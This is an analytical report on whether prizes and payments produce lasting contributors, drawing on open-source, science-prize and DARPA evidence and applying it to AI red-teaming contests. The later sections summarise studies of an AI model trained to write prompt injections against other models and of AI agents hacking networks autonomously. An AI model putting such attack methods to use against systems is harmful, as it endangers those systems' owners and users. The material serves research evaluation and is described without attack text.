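Acland and Levy (2013) ran a similar experiment and followed people for longer. They found a small short-run habit that decayed substantially over the semester break. In an early version of their paper, they estimated the gain at 0.188 visits a week, or about one extra visit every five weeks.

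Even that gain is doubtful, because the published *Comment on “Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance”* shows that the habit result was based on misreported estimates and that the correct ones don't confirm it. The follow-up gives little support to the original finding. But neither team found that the payments had put people off exercise, which counts against a general rule that people stop doing things they were once paid to do. Many of the students may have thought of exercise as a chore, leaving little enjoyment for the payments to crowd out.

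### Unpaid awards on Wikipedia

Gallus (2017), in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*, tested recognition without money. Each month from September 2012 to July 2013, Gallus and a group of experienced editors screened newcomers to the German-language Wikipedia to exclude vandals and advertisers. About 370 people passed each month, and Gallus chose 150 of them at random to receive an award called the Edelweiss with Star. The award was a picture and a message on the editor's own page and a place on a public list of winners. Most editors use pseudonyms, so the award could do little for anyone's career.

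The experiment included 4,007 newcomers. The next month, 42% of those who received an award were active, compared with 35% of those who did not. Because the awards were assigned at random, the seven-point gap is an effect of the award and not of the winners' talent. The gap was four points (36% against 32%) when only article edits counted as activity. Gallus reports that award winners remained more likely to be active in each of the following four quarters.

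That is the most convincing lasting effect in this literature, but it isn't evidence for prizes promised in advance. Nobody had promised the newcomers anything, so they couldn't have been working for the award. The rewards also hadn't entirely stopped. Winners could still earn a second and a third star, and some may have kept contributing to get the next one.

### After a paid summer of programming

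Open-source software is a better test case for AI safety, because the work takes skill and many people do it unpaid. Since 2005, Google Summer of Code has paid students to write code for open-source projects for three months, with a mentor from the project. One of its stated aims is to help projects find new long-term developers. In *How Long and How Much*, Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2017) measured how long 367 students from the 2013 to 2015 programmes, when the stipend was $5,500, kept making commits (saved changes to a project's code) after the programme ended.

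| Still contributing after | Newcomers to the project | Students with earlier experience |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 43% | 47% |
| Six months | 26% | 33% |
| One year | 16% | 23% |

Google paid $5,500 per newcomer, or about $34,000 for each one who was still contributing a year later, not counting the mentors' time. After the programme, the newcomers who lasted more than a year made commits on a median of only 14 separate days. Counting them as active in a retention rate is accurate, but it makes them look more active than they were.

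The volume of code followed a similar pattern. The students added or removed 11.5 million lines before the programme, 81.9 million during it and 19.1 million afterwards, which would make the lasting share about 11%. But the programme ran for three months, while the later work could be spread over more than a year, so the monthly rate must have fallen much further than the totals suggest. In two of the three years, the number of commits students made before and after the programme did not differ significantly.

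The results for the 60 experienced students do not show whether a stipend weakened their interest in contributing. All of them had worked on their project before, and 29 made no commits after the programme, which could be a sign of crowding out. But 47 had taken part in an earlier Summer of Code, so much of their previous work had been paid too. The other 13 had joined their projects without the programme, and they are too few to draw a conclusion from.

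Students report contributing more afterwards than the records show. Silva, Wiese and colleagues (2019), in *Google Summer of Code*, surveyed 141 former students. 57% said they had planned to keep contributing, and 83% said they had done so, at least rarely, but only about 55% of the students in the 2017 study had made any commits afterwards. People who stayed involved were probably more likely to answer the survey, and some may have counted help other than code. Contest organisers who ask entrants whether they intend to continue are likely to get similarly optimistic answers.

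When students explained in their own words why they had joined, 60% mentioned the stipend, more than any other reason. But only about 30% said they would not have joined without it, compared with 67% for a technical challenge and 44% for something to put on a CV. However, 91% of the 53 mentors who responded thought the stipend was essential to students. Students may understate their interest in money, but wanting a CV entry could explain just as much of the later drop in activity, because students already have the entry by September.

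The records also miss some successes. The 2017 study followed each student only in the assigned project, so students who moved to another appear to have quit. It also found that 12 of the 367 had mentored in the programme by 2015, a good sign of commitment, and more may have done so later.

It is hard to know whether 16% after a year is good without a comparison group. *Same Project, Different Start* (Ouf and Guizani, 2026) matched 2,001 newcomers who arrived through Summer of Code or three other events with 2,001 who joined the same projects on their own. The event newcomers stayed for a median of 8.2 months, compared with 4.8 for the others. About 12.1% of the event newcomers joined their project's core, the small group who write 80% of its code, compared with 9.6% of the others.

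These results favour the events, but the comparison is imperfect. Ouf and Guizani paired people who had made similar numbers of commits, and an event can itself change that number. They also left out anyone with fewer than three commits, although about half of open-source contributors make only one. If an event attracts many people who make one change and leave, the comparison won't show it. An earlier study of Mozilla that they cite found that people who came through its introductory programmes were half as likely to stay long term.

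### Bounties on single tasks

Summer of Code pays someone for a season, whereas a bounty pays for one job, such as fixing a bug or adding a requested feature. In *Bounties in Open Source Development on GitHub*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2019) examined 3,509 requests from 2012 to 2017 with bounties totalling $406,425 on a website called Bountysource. Developers had closed 62.7% of the requests, but nobody collected the money for almost a third of those. Sometimes several developers had solved the problem together and the site could pay only one of them. Other developers weren't interested in being paid.

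The size of a bounty was only weakly correlated (0.14) with whether someone finished the job and collected the money, accounting for about 2% of the variation. Bounties did better when people offered them soon after the request appeared, and in projects that used bounties often. In projects that had only ever offered one, the amount was the most important factor. A project that pays regularly may attract developers who check it for new work, while one with a single bounty has to get their attention with money.

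Every request in the study had a bounty, so the results don't show how much a bounty raised the chance of a fix or sped it up. The closest evidence on speed is about donations. *GitHub Sponsors* (2022) cites earlier research in which projects that received donations resolved problems faster and had more commits, but only for a short time.

Zhou and colleagues also didn't follow the developers after they were paid. Bounties went to 882 people, under 2% of the 46,000 developers registered on the site, and they averaged fewer than three each. Such a small, occasional workforce may be enough to clear a few awkward jobs, but these figures are weak evidence that bounties give projects new regular contributors.

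### Sponsored developers

In May 2019 GitHub introduced a third arrangement, Sponsors, which lets anyone make one-time or monthly payments to a developer. *Who, What, Why and How?* (2021) covers 8,028 developers who had signed up to receive money, only 14.1% of whom had received any. Sponsorship increased their activity slightly, but the increase didn't last.

Conti, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Innovation in Open Source*, separated the effect of hoping for money from the effect of receiving it. Among about 100,000 users, they compared developers who signed up for a sponsorship program with a random group who hadn't. After the program launched, the developers who signed up started over 50% more new projects and made over 50% more commits than the comparison group would suggest. Those who then found a sponsor started fewer new projects and did less community work, such as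 raising problems for others to discuss, but their number of commits didn't fall. The declines were long-lasting, whatever the amount of money.

Conti and colleagues interpret the decline as crowding out. Their evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that developers worked unusually hard to attract a sponsor and eased off once they had one. They partly acknowledge this when they compare the early surge to an academic's efforts before tenure. Crowding out in the strict sense would mean that developers ended up contributing less than before the programme existed, but Conti and colleagues think the programme's net effect on output was probably positive. NBER's *Open-Source Software Creators*, a summary for general readers, says that financial rewards may be a disincentive for these developers, which is too strong for a programme that probably raised output.

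Having a sponsor seems to have mattered more than the amount of money. GitHub at first matched each developer's sponsorship for a year, up to $5,000. When the matching ended, sponsored developers' income roughly halved, but Conti and colleagues detected no change in the developers' activity. This is the closest the sponsorship research comes to testing what happens when pay stops, but it is only a partial test because the developers still had their sponsors.

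Sponsorship may also change which work people do. Medappa and Tunc, in *Sponsorship Funding in Open-Source Software*, found that it increased maintenance, which developers tend to find less rewarding. Among the contributors most involved in the community, it crowded out the creation of new software. This fits the laboratory result for dull tasks, and it might be a good trade for a sponsor. Curl's maintainers, for example, found it far harder to get people to repair and review code than to get people with new findings.

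### Mentors, teams and recognition

The cases with some lasting effect gave people more than a payment. Summer of Code students, for instance, had a mentor. Ouf and Guizani found that 14.0% of newcomers from mentored programmes became core contributors, compared with 10.6% from events such as Hacktoberfest, which use game-like rewards to encourage a short burst of contributions. About 69% of mentored newcomers worked steadily through their first 12 weeks, while 61% of those from the game-like events started with a burst that soon faded. Steady contributors stayed for a median of 13 months, however they joined, compared with eight months for those who started with a burst.

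Newcomers can also come to depend on their mentors. The median mentored newcomer was active for 5.9 months, including about three months in the programme, so half left within roughly three months of its end. Newcomers from the game-like events stayed for a median of 9.8 months, but that figure includes only those who carried on after the event, so comparing the two can't show that mentoring shortens people's stay. Ouf and Guizani suggest giving people continuing duties and a group of peers when the mentoring ends, but nobody has yet tested this on these programmes.

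Having a place in a team is the most likely reason people continue, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. On Wikipedia, award winners were more willing to do tedious coordination work behind the scenes, which Gallus takes as a sign that they had begun to see themselves as members of the community. Among Summer of Code students who already knew their project, those who had contributed most beforehand tended to stay longest. Among newcomers, nothing in the records was a good predictor of how long they stayed, including how much code they wrote during the summer. A sponsor therefore can't identify who will stay just by looking for the most productive entrants.

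It is less clear whether tasks that teach skills keep people contributing. About 41% of the surveyed students mentioned learning as a reason for joining, mostly to gain real-world experience. But a student who has learned to program well may take those skills to a job that leaves no time for volunteering. Teaching may therefore benefit the field more than the project that paid for it.

The evidence is strongest for public recognition, because Gallus assigned it at random. The type of recognition probably matters. The Wikipedia award came early, went to ordinary newcomers, and left them something further to aim for. A contest leaderboard mainly recognises the people at the top, who need encouragement least. It shows everyone else how far behind they are, which is more like criticism than the praise that increased motivation in the laboratory.

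### How far this applies to AI red-teaming

Some red-teamers resemble the people most at risk of crowding out. Kameron Bettridge began jailbreaking models for fun, and one of the top finishers in Microsoft's contest treated it as a puzzle. Contests pay for good performance, and in the 1999 meta-analysis that kind of reward had a negative effect, though the smallest of the three. The risk is greatest for hobbyists who were probing models and sharing what they found before anyone paid them. A newcomer who would never otherwise have tried has little unpaid activity to lose.

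For most entrants, crowding out is probably a smaller problem than having nothing to continue afterward. Summer of Code gave students three months, a mentor and a project whose maintainers wanted them back, and about one in six newcomers was still contributing a little a year later. A contest that lasts a few weeks and offers neither a mentor nor a project to return to would probably retain a smaller share. Summer of Code's results are a better guide to mentored AI safety fellowships, which resemble it much more closely than contests do.

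Differences in access also weaken the comparison. The students in the gym experiments could still use the gym after the payments ended, and anyone can edit Wikipedia or offer code to an open-source project. When a red-teaming contest closes, participants may lose access to the target and permission to attack the company's models. Activity could then fall to zero even among people who would gladly have continued, and an organiser who looked only at activity levels might wrongly conclude that payment had reduced their interest.

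After a contest ends, volunteers can still attack models they download, but they may lack a reason to. A Wikipedia editor's work goes into an article people read, and a programmer's change goes into software people use. But someone who finds a weakness in a downloaded model may have nobody to send it to.

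## Have science and engineering prizes created lasting fields?

Contestants are more likely to carry on if their work belongs to a field with colleagues, employers and somewhere to send results. Science and engineering prizes have a much longer record than AI contests, and a few are famous for starting industries. Most prizes aren't famous, so it is safer to begin with studies that cover many of them.

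### Research topics after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, followed 11,539 research topics whose contributors won recognition prizes and similar awards between 1970 and 2007. They linked each award to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. They compared each topic with five others from the same discipline whose papers, citations and researchers had grown in number at the same pace over the ten years before the award.

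Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had 40% more papers a year than the matched topics and were attracting 37% more new scientists. Nearly half of these newcomers were publishing for the first time. The gap grew from 17–30% after five years, depending on the measure, to 25–55% after ten. By contrast, AI contests usually produce a burst of activity that soon fades.

Prizewinning topics also had 55% more continuing scientists, which Jin and colleagues describe as retaining more of them. But this is a count of people, so it rises when more people join a topic, even if the share who stay is unchanged.

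Matching topics by their past growth can't fully establish that the prizes caused the later growth. A committee may honour a topic because its members can see that it is about to grow quickly, perhaps because a new instrument has made it easier to study. Jin and colleagues therefore treat their result as a statistical association. They also checked whether extra funding explained the growth, using 2,853 topics supported by the US National Institutes of Health. It doesn't appear to, since grants from that agency stayed roughly flat after the prize.

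Researchers switching topics could also inflate the gap, because the matched topics came from the same discipline. Suppose two topics have 100 researchers each, and a prize draws ten people from one to the other. The prizewinning topic now has 110 researchers and the other 90, a lead of 22%, although the discipline has gained nobody.

Growth also varied widely around these averages. About 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics, compared with the roughly 50% expected by chance. A cash award was associated with only about 2% more growth in citations, which gives sponsors little reason to expect that a larger award would produce a larger field. Whether the honoured work was recent mattered considerably more than whether the prize included cash.

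### Medals for farm machinery

Prizes that sponsors announce in advance are closer to most AI contests. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) analyses such competitions run by the Royal Agricultural Society of England. Between 1839 and 1939, 15,032 inventions competed and the judges made 1,986 awards. The society announced its prizes a year ahead and tested the machines in practical trials, such as harvesting on a working farm.

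Doubling the prize money in a category was associated with 7% more entrants, and offering one more medal was associated with 12% more. Offering a gold medal was associated with 53% more, but the society often offered money in the same categories, and the gold medal's effect is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the money.

More entrants don't necessarily mean more invention, so the study also counted patents. It found no detectable effect on patenting over the whole century. The best evidence comes from 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a schedule fixed in 1855, so it couldn't move them to whichever machines were already improving quickly. In those years, doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more patents, while a gold medal was associated with 12% to 16% more.

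Medals probably worked because farmers were waiting to buy the machines. The typical cash prize was about a third of the price of one winning machine, so it can't have paid for much development. But a winner could advertise the society's approval to customers. The Royal Society of Arts, by contrast, at first refused prizes to patented inventions. *Prestige and Profit* finds that inventors with commercially valuable products usually chose a patent and ignored the society's prizes.

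Brunt and colleagues tested whether the prizes made inventors switch from one kind of machine to another and found no sign that they did. Patents also rose among inventors who never entered the competitions, perhaps because they learned from the list of prizes what farmers needed. Some inventors may have delayed a patent to coincide with a show, which would exaggerate the prizes' apparent effect on patenting.

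The study can't show whether the extra invention lasted. It compares years in which a type of machine had a prize with years in which it didn't, which detects temporary rises well. But a lasting rise would also increase invention in the years without a prize, so the comparison would partly miss it.

### Winners who move on

A prize may expand work on a topic even as the winner leaves it. The Fields Medal, the most prestigious award in mathematics, goes every four years to a few mathematicians under 40, and its founder hoped it would encourage them to achieve more. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2013) compared 47 medallists with 43 contenders who had won other major prizes. Before the medal, both groups published three or four papers a year. Afterwards, the medallists' output fell by about 24% relative to the contenders', and they took on slightly fewer students.

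The medallists also published more in fields far from their earlier work. The share of their papers in such fields rose from about 5% to 25%, compared with 10% for the contenders. Borjas and Doran estimate that medallists wrote about 0.6 more papers a year in unfamiliar fields, and that each such paper took about 0.2 years longer to prepare. The extra preparation would take 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 years annually, or 12% of their time, which accounts for about half of the drop in output.

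Some of this exploration was very valuable. Stephen Smale won the Fields Medal for work in topology, the study of shapes that stretch without tearing, and then helped build the mathematics of chaos theory. A count of topology papers would reflect his move away from the field but not his contribution to chaos theory.

The Fields Medal came with $15,000, so winners' freedom to explore probably came from its prestige and the job offers that followed. AI safety prizes carry much less prestige, and their winners are less likely to feel that they have nothing left to prove. Borjas and Doran also warn that in sciences that need more equipment than mathematics, a prize might raise the winner's output by bringing in funding.

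### Driverless cars

Four engineering and computing prizes show how much depends on what happens after a contest.

| Prize | Money on offer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA vehicle races, 2004–2007 | about $5 million | No finishers in 2004; winners in 2005 and 2007 |
| Ansari X Prize, 1996–2004 | $10 million | Won in 2004 |
| Google Lunar X Prize, 2007–2018 | $30 million | Nobody reached the Moon in time |
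| Netflix Prize, 2006–2009 | $1 million | Won in 2009 |

DARPA, which later ran the AI Cyber Challenge, wanted vehicles that could drive themselves through dangerous areas. DARPA (2014) reports that 15 vehicles set out across the Mojave Desert in March 2004 and that the best covered 7.5 of the 142 miles. The next day, the agency announced another race. In 2005 five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and in 2007 six of 11 finalists completed a mock city course among moving traffic.

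People from DARPA's self-driving races are unusually easy to trace. Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's winning team in 2005, ran the self-driving car project that Google started in 2009. New Equipment Digest (2017) reports that Thrun's first five hires had all competed in the 2007 race. One of them, Chris Urmson, had led the winning team from Carnegie Mellon University and later headed the start-up Aurora. Others from the races co-founded Argo AI and Zoox. Shift Magazine (2019) reports that Kyle Vogt, a co-founder of Cruise, had worked on a vehicle for the 2004 race as an undergraduate. Torc, which grew out of Virginia Tech's team, still employed several original members 14 years after the last race (Torc's *14 Years After the DARPA Urban Challenge*).

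The races also produced a laser sensor that other people wanted. Route Fifty's *Engines of change* (2007) describes how Velodyne, a maker of hi-fi equipment, entered the 2005 race, found the available laser sensors inadequate and invented a better one. Its first customers were teams in the 2007 race. The sensor cost about $75,000 in 2007, and comparable devices now cost a few hundred dollars (Buntz, 2025, *DARPA Grand Challenge at 21*).

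Scientific American's *Innovations from a Robot Rally* notes that by 2002, before DARPA's first race, the US military had already paid for more than a decade of research on autonomous vehicles. Thrun and Urmson were already professional roboticists, so the races didn't bring them into the field. But the races gave Thrun a good way to judge whom to hire, and Google co-founder Larry Page flew in to watch the final.

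Private money then supported the work for far longer than the races had. Larry Burns, who led research at General Motors at the time of the races, said the car industry had expected the technology between 2030 and 2040. He credited Google's founders with bringing it forward by at least a decade. Burns wasn't a neutral judge, because he consulted for Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, but the amounts invested support his point. According to Waymo's *Accelerating our global growth* (2026), the company raised $16 billion in February 2026. That was about 3,200 times the prize money in all three races. Bloomberg's *Waymo Raises $16 Billion From Alphabet and Others to Expand* (2026) put the share from Alphabet, Google's parent company, at $13 billion, so the project still relied mainly on the same funder 17 years after it began.

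Waymo now has a market. By September 2026 it was carrying passengers in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and that month it completed about 1.5 million driverless rides in California. But it drove nearly half of its miles there without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Other companies lost their backers before they got that far. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in 2024.

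Buntz recalls that Congress had set a goal of making a third of ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015, which the military fell far short of. The field lasted because companies saw a civilian use for it. A sponsor could not count on the same outcome in a field without other customers.

### Private spaceflight

The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first privately funded team to fly a crewed craft to space twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won it in October 2004. Brunt and colleagues say that the 26 teams spent more than $100 million, while the X Prize Foundation's own figure, quoted in Scientific American, is a little over $60 million. The teams therefore spent roughly six to ten times the prize money.

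The foundation presents this as a bargain because a sponsor pays only the winner. But the teams never recovered most of the money they spent. Even Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who backed the winner, spent more than $20 million to win $10 million. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, warned in 2004 that prizes don't change the underlying risks and that somebody must still pay researchers for their work.

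Virgin Galactic licensed the winning technology, but its first commercial flight came in June 2023, more than 18 years after the award. Armadillo Aerospace outlasted most of the other losing teams. It won $850,000 in NASA-funded contests for small landers in 2008 and 2009. Its founder, the game programmer John Carmack, paid many of its bills for years before putting it into what he called hibernation in 2013. A Romanian team, ARCA, moved on to the Google Lunar X Prize. Many of the others left little public trace. The field had wealthy enthusiasts and a community of rocket engineers, but few customers who would buy a short trip to space from a losing team.

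The Google Lunar X Prize required private teams to land a craft on the Moon, drive it 500 metres and send back video. After a decade and several extensions, nobody won the main prize because none of the five remaining teams could meet the March 2018 deadline (*The High-Dollar Prize Finds its Limit*). The contest had paid $5.25 million for technical milestones in 2015.

Several teams carried on anyway. SpaceIL, an Israeli non-profit founded to enter the contest, relied mostly on donors to fund a lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019. The Japanese team became ispace, which raised about $90 million from investors shortly before the contest closed. Its landers crashed in 2023 and 2025. Astrobotic, another company that began as a contestant, withdrew in 2016 because it couldn't meet the deadline. It later won a $79.5 million NASA contract, though its first lander failed on the way to the Moon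 in 2024.

These teams had a potential customer that the losing Ansari teams had lacked. In 2018, the year the contest ended, NASA began a programme to buy deliveries to the Moon from private companies. The unclaimed lunar prize therefore arguably left more working organisations than the Ansari prize, which was won. But NASA's money could have produced lunar companies without the contest. The first two companies to make a soft landing, Intuitive Machines in 2024 and Firefly in 2025, both had NASA contracts, and neither had competed for the prize.

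### Netflix's film ratings

Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings for contestants to learn from. The winning team reached the target in 2009 by blending the predictions of hundreds of models.

Netflix never put the full winning system into use. Its engineers explained in 2012 that the gain in accuracy didn't seem worth the work of running something so complicated. Predicting exact star ratings also mattered less because Netflix was moving from posting DVDs, which people rated afterwards, to streaming, where it could see what they watched.

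Netflix did use two simpler methods from an entry that had won a $50,000 progress prize in 2007. One was matrix factorisation, which gives each viewer and each film a short list of numbers. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the viewer's numbers by the film's matching number and adds the results to an average rating. If a viewer's numbers are 0.8 and −0.2 and a film's are 1.0 and 0.5, the prediction is 0.8 × 1.0 + (−0.2) × 0.5, or 0.7 stars above average. The program finds the numbers by adjusting them until its predictions fit the known ratings.

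Contestants described such methods publicly during the competition, and the rules required prizewinners to publish theirs. Researchers and companies could then apply them to shopping or music as easily as to films. Matrix factorisation spread because it was simple and many online businesses already wanted better recommendations. The contest also drew on an established machine-learning community, and several winners worked in corporate research laboratories, so it probably sped up a field that already existed.

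Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that they could identify some of the supposedly anonymous customers in the Netflix Prize data by comparing their ratings with public film reviews. Netflix cancelled a planned second contest in 2010 after a privacy lawsuit. Researchers went on using copies of the ratings for years after Netflix was no longer willing to share them.

### Prizes that left no history

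These four contests are well known partly because they were large or someone won them. Historians seldom write about prizes that attract few entrants and close quietly. This survivorship bias makes the record of prizes look better than it should.

In an invented example, 20 of 100 prizes create lasting fields. Researchers write histories of 15 of the 20 successes but only eight of the 80 failures. Someone who relied on those 23 histories would conclude that 65% of prizes succeed, more than three times the true rate.

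Published research on prizes is somewhat skewed towards successful or well-known cases. Luciano Kay's report for US officials covered three sets of technology prizes, and contestants had won money in all three. Kay later studied the Google Lunar X Prize, and recalls in Route Fifty's *Want to Solve Society's Most Urgent Problems?* (2020) that there was little empirical evidence on prizes in the mid-2000s. Jin and colleagues took their list of prizes from Wikipedia, which is likely to omit obscure ones. The agricultural study is less prone to this bias because it includes losing entries, but it covers a society successful enough to hold shows for a century.

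The same bias affects accounts of a single contest. Journalists start with today's driverless-car companies and look back for founders who took part in the races. Readers learn about Urmson and Vogt but little about the rest of the 195 teams that entered in 2005. A fair test would start with the full list of entrants and track what all of them did afterward.

Challenge Works (2026), which designs prizes, acknowledges that evidence on whether an innovation would have happened without a prize is still emerging. It points out that grants are also hard to evaluate, which is true but doesn't strengthen the case for prizes.

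### What AI safety has now

AI safety already has a research community, as driverless cars and recommendation software did before their contests. It also has employers. Two winners of the ELK contest now work at Anthropic, and AI companies pay Gray Swan to test their models. A strong contestant can therefore find paid work more easily than most losing Ansari teams could.

AI safety also has patrons. Open Philanthropy's grants kept the Forecasting Research Institute going after its 2022 tournament. Google's money did much the same for the roboticists, on a far larger scale. But a few foundations and AI companies supply much of the support for AI safety, and they could change their priorities, as Ford did with Argo.

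AI safety most clearly lacks a large group of customers who can judge the product for themselves. A farmer could watch a reaper cut wheat, and a passenger knows whether a taxi has arrived. Someone who buys access to an AI model can't easily tell whether it would help a stranger make a weapon, and most of the harm would fall on other people. Ordinary buyers alone are therefore unlikely to pay enough for safety, so demand depends heavily on what AI companies choose to do and what governments require.

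Red-teaming is the part of AI safety closest to having a market, because a developer can see whether an attack works and has a commercial reason to stop it. Research on how to align much more capable systems is more like the lunar contest before NASA began buying deliveries, with committed people and a few generous backers but hardly any customers. It also lacks a test of success as clear as reaching the end of a desert course.

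## Is human attack-finding skill still worth building as AI takes over the work?

Developers will pay for human red-teaming only until machines can produce the same attacks more cheaply. AI forecasters have already made a trained pool of human forecasters less valuable, and AI systems now find flaws in software and in other AI models. A contest could therefore train people who stay in the field for years but whose main skill soon loses its value.

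### Professionals against AI agents

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents look for flaws in the live network of a large university, which had about 8,000 connected machines. They paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. Points depended on how serious each flaw was and how hard it was to find and exploit.

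The team ran two versions of its own system, ARTEMIS, in which one AI agent directs a changing group of others. The stronger version came second, with 95 points to the winning professional's 111. The cheaper version beat five of the ten professionals. Six existing agent systems did worse than both versions, and three of the six found nothing, two because they refused the task.

| Ten hours of testing | Valid findings | Cost | Cost per valid finding |
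|---|---|---|---|
| Average professional | 6.9 | $600 | $87 |
| Stronger agent | 9 | $590 | $66 |
| Cheaper agent | 6 | $182 | $30 |

The $600 is an estimate based on ten hours at $60, about the average US wage for this work, rather than the fee the professionals received. The agents' costs cover only the use of the models. A member of the research team also watched every agent run, ready to stop it. Including that person's time at $60 an hour would raise the cost of both agents to about $130 per finding, more than the professionals cost. The saving therefore depends on how far the owner of a network trusts an agent to work alone.

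The agents also made more invalid reports than the professionals. About 18% of the stronger version's findings and 45% of the cheaper one's were invalid, while eight of the ten professionals made no invalid reports.

People and agents missed different flaws. Eight professionals found a serious flaw that required clicking through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS handled badly. ARTEMIS found a flaw on an old server that the professionals' browsers refused to open. When the researchers gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each of them at least once, so its trouble was mostly in noticing promising targets rather than in attacking them.

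The university's IT staff knew about the test and allowed activity they would normally have blocked. The sample was too small for statistical tests. Four of the researchers were affiliated with Gray Swan, which sells both human and automated testing. The models they used are more than a year old, so the results probably understate what agents can do now.

### A prompt-injection contest replayed by AI

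The most direct comparison for AI red-teaming is less favourable to people. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to write prompt injections by having it attack models that were learning to resist at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports testing the model against GPT-5.1 in a replica of Gray Swan's late-2025 contest. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human contestants.

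In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) also tried GPT-5.5, a general model without this training. It roughly matched the contestants' average success rate, even when it couldn't test its attacks on the target first. This suggests that an ordinary contestant's skill had already lost most of its advantage before anyone built a specialised attacker.

OpenAI ran this comparison on its own product, and the conditions weren't quite equal. The contestants had several models to attack and may not have put their best work into GPT-5.1. GPT-Red's training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind, and OpenAI doesn't say what it cost. But these differences are unlikely to explain the gap between 84% and 13%.

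People are no longer the only ones who can invent attacks. An early version of GPT-Red found a class of attack that was new to OpenAI and succeeded at least 95% of the time against GPT-5.1. Other researchers discovered the same class independently at about the same time. Wallace and colleagues reasonably caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people at everything, since people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss.

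GPT-Red has had less training in jailbreaks, long conversations and images. OpenAI doubled its top reward for a biological jailbreak in the same month that it announced GPT-Red. It evidently still expected outsiders to find some weaknesses that its own systems would miss.

### Experts are losing their lead too

In conventional hacking, AI first caught up with average competitors. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November 2025 contest in which Hack The Box gave AI-assisted and all-human teams the same 36 challenges. The AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the all-human teams, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5% of teams. One all-human team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

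An AI agent working alone would have placed second among the human teams in a 24-hour university contest. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran 12 combinations of agent and model on the 17 new challenges the students faced. The best combination needed about four hours of running time and $95 in fees. The agents had up to three attempts at each challenge, but the human teams had AI help.

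By December 2026 the best models could do much harder work. The UK government's AI Security Institute reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help or a planted way in. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) notes that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer".

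The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. GPT-6 Astra also did worse on real software than in simulations. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports success rates of 63% on easy tasks and 30% on medium ones against current products with no planted flaws.

The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that models anyone can download trailed the best closed models by four to five months on 70 hacking tasks, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. A small company that can't afford a professional tester may soon have a capable automated one, and criminals may soon have one too.

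### Learning when AI can do the exercise

Many security professionals learned by competing in capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to recover hidden text called a flag. In *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions*, Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) interviewed a player they call Jammy, who had planned to learn cryptography but found that a language model could do it all and decided there was no real need. Jammy still works by hand in familiar categories, so AI replaced only the skill Jammy had yet to learn.

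Another player, who competes at national-team level, finds it demotivating to open a challenge and see that dozens of teams have already solved it. The same player helped run an event for younger people, where the organisers gave teams a model that could explain ideas but not solve the challenges. Many teams asked it for answers, failed to get them, and lost interest instead of trying the problem themselves.

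Three interviews are too few to show how common this is, but Tang and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their chat records. Before the contest, 80% of the participants they studied expected to work with the AI by trial and error, but during it the most common approach was to hand over a whole task. Participants typically ran a suggested command and pasted back the result within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of suggestions after reviewing them. People who work this way may win points without learning much. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) cites a study in which using AI on tasks that required a new skill made programmers learn less of it and saved them little time.

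### More people can start

The opposite view is that AI helps beginners get started and shifts the skill they need from finding flaws to directing and checking a tool. Schachner and Wachter followed one student, who was also one of the two authors, for almost a year. The student had run computer systems for about six years but had never entered a hacking contest. An AI agent made it easier to start by giving an overview of each problem and a structure for tackling it, but it also raised problems of trust and dependency. The study had only one learner and no comparison without AI, so it can't show how much the student would have learned anyway.

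Tang and colleagues provide somewhat broader evidence. Among participants who knew little about hacking contests but were experienced with AI, 64% earned middling or high scores. Among those with neither kind of experience, 85% solved one challenge or none. But the researchers measured AI skill by asking how many security challenges people had already solved with AI, so anyone who scored well on that measure had practised security too. The results are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that AI skill can partly replace security knowledge.

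What beginners got from the AI depended on how they used it. One participant with no experience kept asking it to explain things, used the answers to plan the next step, and solved several challenges. Macaulay and colleagues describe a newer player whose assistant confidently worked out the wrong route for a ship. The player found the mistake by checking the coordinates by hand, and considered the checking the most instructive part of the challenge. AI can therefore help people learn if they have a reason to question it, but a contest that rewards only the flag gives them little reason to.

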